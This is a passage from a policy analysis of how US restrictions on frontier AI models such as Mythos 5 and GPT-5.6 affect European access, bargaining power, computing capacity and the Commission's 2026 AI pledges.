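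Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes the wait to the American controls and to long negotiations over what ENISA could do with the model. ENISA is allowed to use it only for defence and has not received the newer Mythos 5.1. Britain's AI Security Institute reportedly has not received 5.1 either.

ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra much sooner, within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The difference suggests that access depends more on the developer's willingness and Washington's attitude to the particular model than on a general policy towards Europe. The AI Office gained the power to demand models in August, but the Commission hasn't said whether this influenced Anthropic.

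### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

While the controls on Anthropic were still in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied but wrote in its announcement that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

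Government researchers then tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer their questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, about two weeks after the limited launch. A source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

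Both accounts can be accurate. The executive order forbids a compulsory licence, but the government had just shut down a competitor's models, so OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion. The limits applied to most Americans as well as to foreigners. Europeans may therefore lose access to a model, at least for a time, because of an American safety decision unrelated to European rules.

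### What each side would lose

If the EU closed its market to American models or the United States stopped supplying them, the immediate effect would be the same. Europeans would stop using the models, and American companies would lose the European revenue from them. An example with invented numbers shows how the losses depend on the gap in capability.

Suppose the best American model is worth 130 to European users and costs them 40, while the best alternative is worth 90 and costs 10. Europeans gain 90 from the American model and would gain 80 from the alternative, so they would lose 10 if trade stopped. The American companies receive 40 and spend 15 running the model for Europeans, so they would lose 25. If the American model improves until it is worth 160 and its price stays the same, the Europeans' loss rises to 40.

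| | Small gap | Wide gap | Wide gap, with customers waiting elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europeans' loss if trade stops | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| American companies' loss if trade stops | 25 | 25 | 5 |

The last column assumes that the companies are short of computing power. If Europeans left, the companies could sell most of the freed capacity to other customers and would lose only 5.

Suppose an EU safety rule is worth 20 to Europeans and costs the American companies 15. With a small gap, the rule survives, because the companies would lose 25 by leaving and Europeans would keep the rule even if that meant losing the models. With a wide gap, Europeans would give up the rule to keep the models, but the companies would still lose more by leaving than by complying, so a threat to leave wouldn't be believable. In the last column, leaving costs the companies less than complying, so their threat is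 believable and the EU has to give way.

So a widening gap makes Europe more vulnerable but doesn't by itself make American threats more believable. That depends on whether the companies need European customers. Europe's market also gives it more leverage when American companies earn more there. If the companies used the wide gap to raise their price from 40 to 60, for example, the Europeans' loss would fall to 20 and the companies' loss would rise to 45.

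Computing power seems scarce. AI Frontiers notes that Anthropic tightened its limits on paying users at busy hours in March 2026, and by May had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity from xAI, a competitor. This suggests that a frontier developer could replace some lost European sales fairly quickly. Doing so would be harder if the shortage eased or European customers paid more than others.

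The example leaves out that the American government doesn't bear the companies' losses directly. In June it cut off supply because of a security concern, not to change any European rule, and it accepted costs that would have made little sense in a trade dispute. Europe could therefore lose access even when withholding a model hurts American companies more than it hurts Europeans.

In June the gap between withheld and available models was small for most purposes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AI Frontiers judged comparable to Fable 5, remained available, as did open models that were only months behind. The main exception was cyberdefence. A hospital can write letters well enough with last year's model, but it may not be able to protect its network with that model if attackers have this year's. The gap therefore matters most in security, where the American government is most likely to restrict access.

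Each side can also punish one company with less disruption than stopping all trade would cause. If the Commission ordered one American model off the market, most European customers could switch to another. A ban on all American models would be far more disruptive, since by a figure Nagrath cites, more than 76 percent of German companies using AI rely on them. The United States likewise hurt Europe only mildly by restricting Anthropic while OpenAI kept selling.

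American restrictions on AI models could do less harm at home if developers learned to exclude particular countries without disturbing anyone else, and Washington could then threaten them more often. The June order hurt Americans too because Anthropic couldn't verify nationality, and it cut off foreign employees whom the company needed. At a G7 summit that month, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, warns that access would then become a privilege that the United States could withdraw at will.

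European countries also supply things American developers need. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines required to produce the most advanced chips, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan control other parts of the supply chain. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that no export controls on frontier AI will work without these allies. But a ban on selling chip-making machines would mainly affect future factories, while the American order took effect the same evening. The ban would also hurt ASML, which relies on American components.

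Withholding models would also hurt the United States later if its customers looked for other suppliers. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026), who was acting commerce secretary in 2013, compares the embargo with Edward Snowden's revelations of American surveillance that year. He recalls that Europeans responded to the revelations by seeking alternatives to American technology, and counts some 46 countries that now put public money into their own AI projects.

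The comparison also shows how slowly customers leave. According to Nolan, the EU still relies on foreign countries for 70 percent of its cloud computing, 13 years after Snowden's leaks. Distrust led Europeans to write laws and bring court cases, but not to build successful competitors on a similar scale. AI users may switch more easily, because Chinese developers offer good models that anyone can download and American export controls can't restrict. But a European government that switched from American to Chinese models would still depend on foreign developers for improvements.

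Withholding a model can also weaken the AI Act's reach, which depends on the model being on the EU market. If Washington keeps a model out of Europe, its developer may have no obligations to the AI Office, even though criminals could use the model against European companies. And if the AI Office demanded a model that an American order barred foreigners from receiving, the developer could not comply with both.

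### Computing capacity and new alliances

The Commission had published a package on technological sovereignty on 3 June, nine days before the American order. It includes a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which is meant to triple data-centre capacity in the EU within five to seven years. The package also covers chips and open-source software, with about €422 billion ($490 billion) of investment expected over ten years. Nolan reports that the Commission had not confirmed where the money would come from.

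Even if the money appears, about $49 billion a year for chips, data centres, cloud, AI and software together is modest for this industry. AI Frontiers puts Meta's planned investment for 2026 alone at $125 billion, and notes that Meta's models still trail those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Tripling Europe's computing capacity would also leave its share of the world total unchanged if everyone else tripled theirs.

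If the aim of the data centres is independence, they need European operators and models, and ideally European chips. The draft law is weak on this, because only about 10 percent of public cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European control. Caffarra called the package "very feeble". If the aim is bargaining power, American companies could be the tenants. AI Frontiers recommends this, arguing that a laboratory that needs European data centres has more reason to keep Europe supplied. In the example above, having American tenants would increase the American companies' loss if trade stopped, but it would do less to prevent an order based on national security.

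Some European politicians want to share the cost with other countries. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling computing power with Britain, Canada, Australia and Singapore. AI Frontiers cites the merger of Germany's Aleph Alpha with Canada's Cohere as an early example of such cooperation, and the Eurofighter, a combat aircraft that several European governments paid for together, as a model for larger projects. A coalition would have more customers and more of the chip supply chain than the EU alone. But its members would have to agree on who gets the computing power in a crisis, and they could be tempted by separate deals with Washington.

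Sandra Wachter, a professor at the University of Oxford, told Nolan that Europe could concentrate on smaller, more efficient models instead of trying to match American ones. She doubted that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost. Her approach is sensible for routine work, but less so for cyberdefence.

Governments have already replaced American suppliers in a few sensitive areas. The German Marshall Fund reports that France's domestic intelligence agency is dropping the American company Palantir for the French firm ChapsVision, and that its German counterpart has made a similar change. The Fund expects Europe to use its own systems for national security data and keep American ones for most commercial work, because full independence isn't achievable.

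The Commission has also worked on access to foreign models. In July it presented a plan on AI and cybersecurity, and with ENISA it is designing a standard procedure for accessing advanced models. According to Techzine, a secure platform for testing them should be ready by the end of 2026. Arranging access this way is cheaper than building a frontier model and would have shortened the argument over how ENISA could use Mythos, but it still works only if the developer and the American government are willing to share.

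### Von der Leyen's September pledges

In her annual speech on 16 September 2026, von der Leyen said that Europe didn't need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. A year earlier she had called European AI "essential" to the continent's independence. Her new position resembles the follower's strategy in Acemoglu and colleagues' theory, in which a country lets others advance the frontier and benefits from the results. That strategy works only while the leader keeps sharing, and the June order had just shown that the leader might stop.

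The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists the Commission president's promises on AI. The Commission would bring the main frontier laboratories together to discuss how Europe could support the industry's efforts to "pace the frontier", or control how fast the most capable models advance. It would work with like-minded countries on testing models and on early warnings of danger. In November, it would also present initiatives to increase the use of AI in health, transport, farming, manufacturing, defence and space.

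Sceptics in the European Parliament answered that most leading developers are based outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026). Europe can invite the laboratories to a meeting but can't make them slow down. Von der Leyen had said in her speech that the companies' chief executives were asking for a slower pace on self-improving models. If they mean it, a government outside the race between the United States and China might be a useful host for talks, because a developer could accept limits there without appearing to give in to a rival. But the companies would need to trust that their competitors, including Chinese ones, would slow down too, and the EU can't guarantee that.

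Others objected to the content of the speech. Cori Crider, who heads the Future of Tech Institute, complained to Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen had copied the language of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, almost word for word. Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface thought Europe did not need to win the race to build the largest models, but would need enough expertise in models and hardware to keep any advantage in using AI. Without that expertise, Europe might also struggle to judge what the laboratories told it at the meeting.

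Risto Uuk, of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed von der Leyen's frankness about the dangers but said Brussels still had no "clear red lines". He also asked what Europe would do if a developer could not show that a system remained under human control. The AI Act lets the Commission order such a model off the European market, but the developer could keep training and using it in California.
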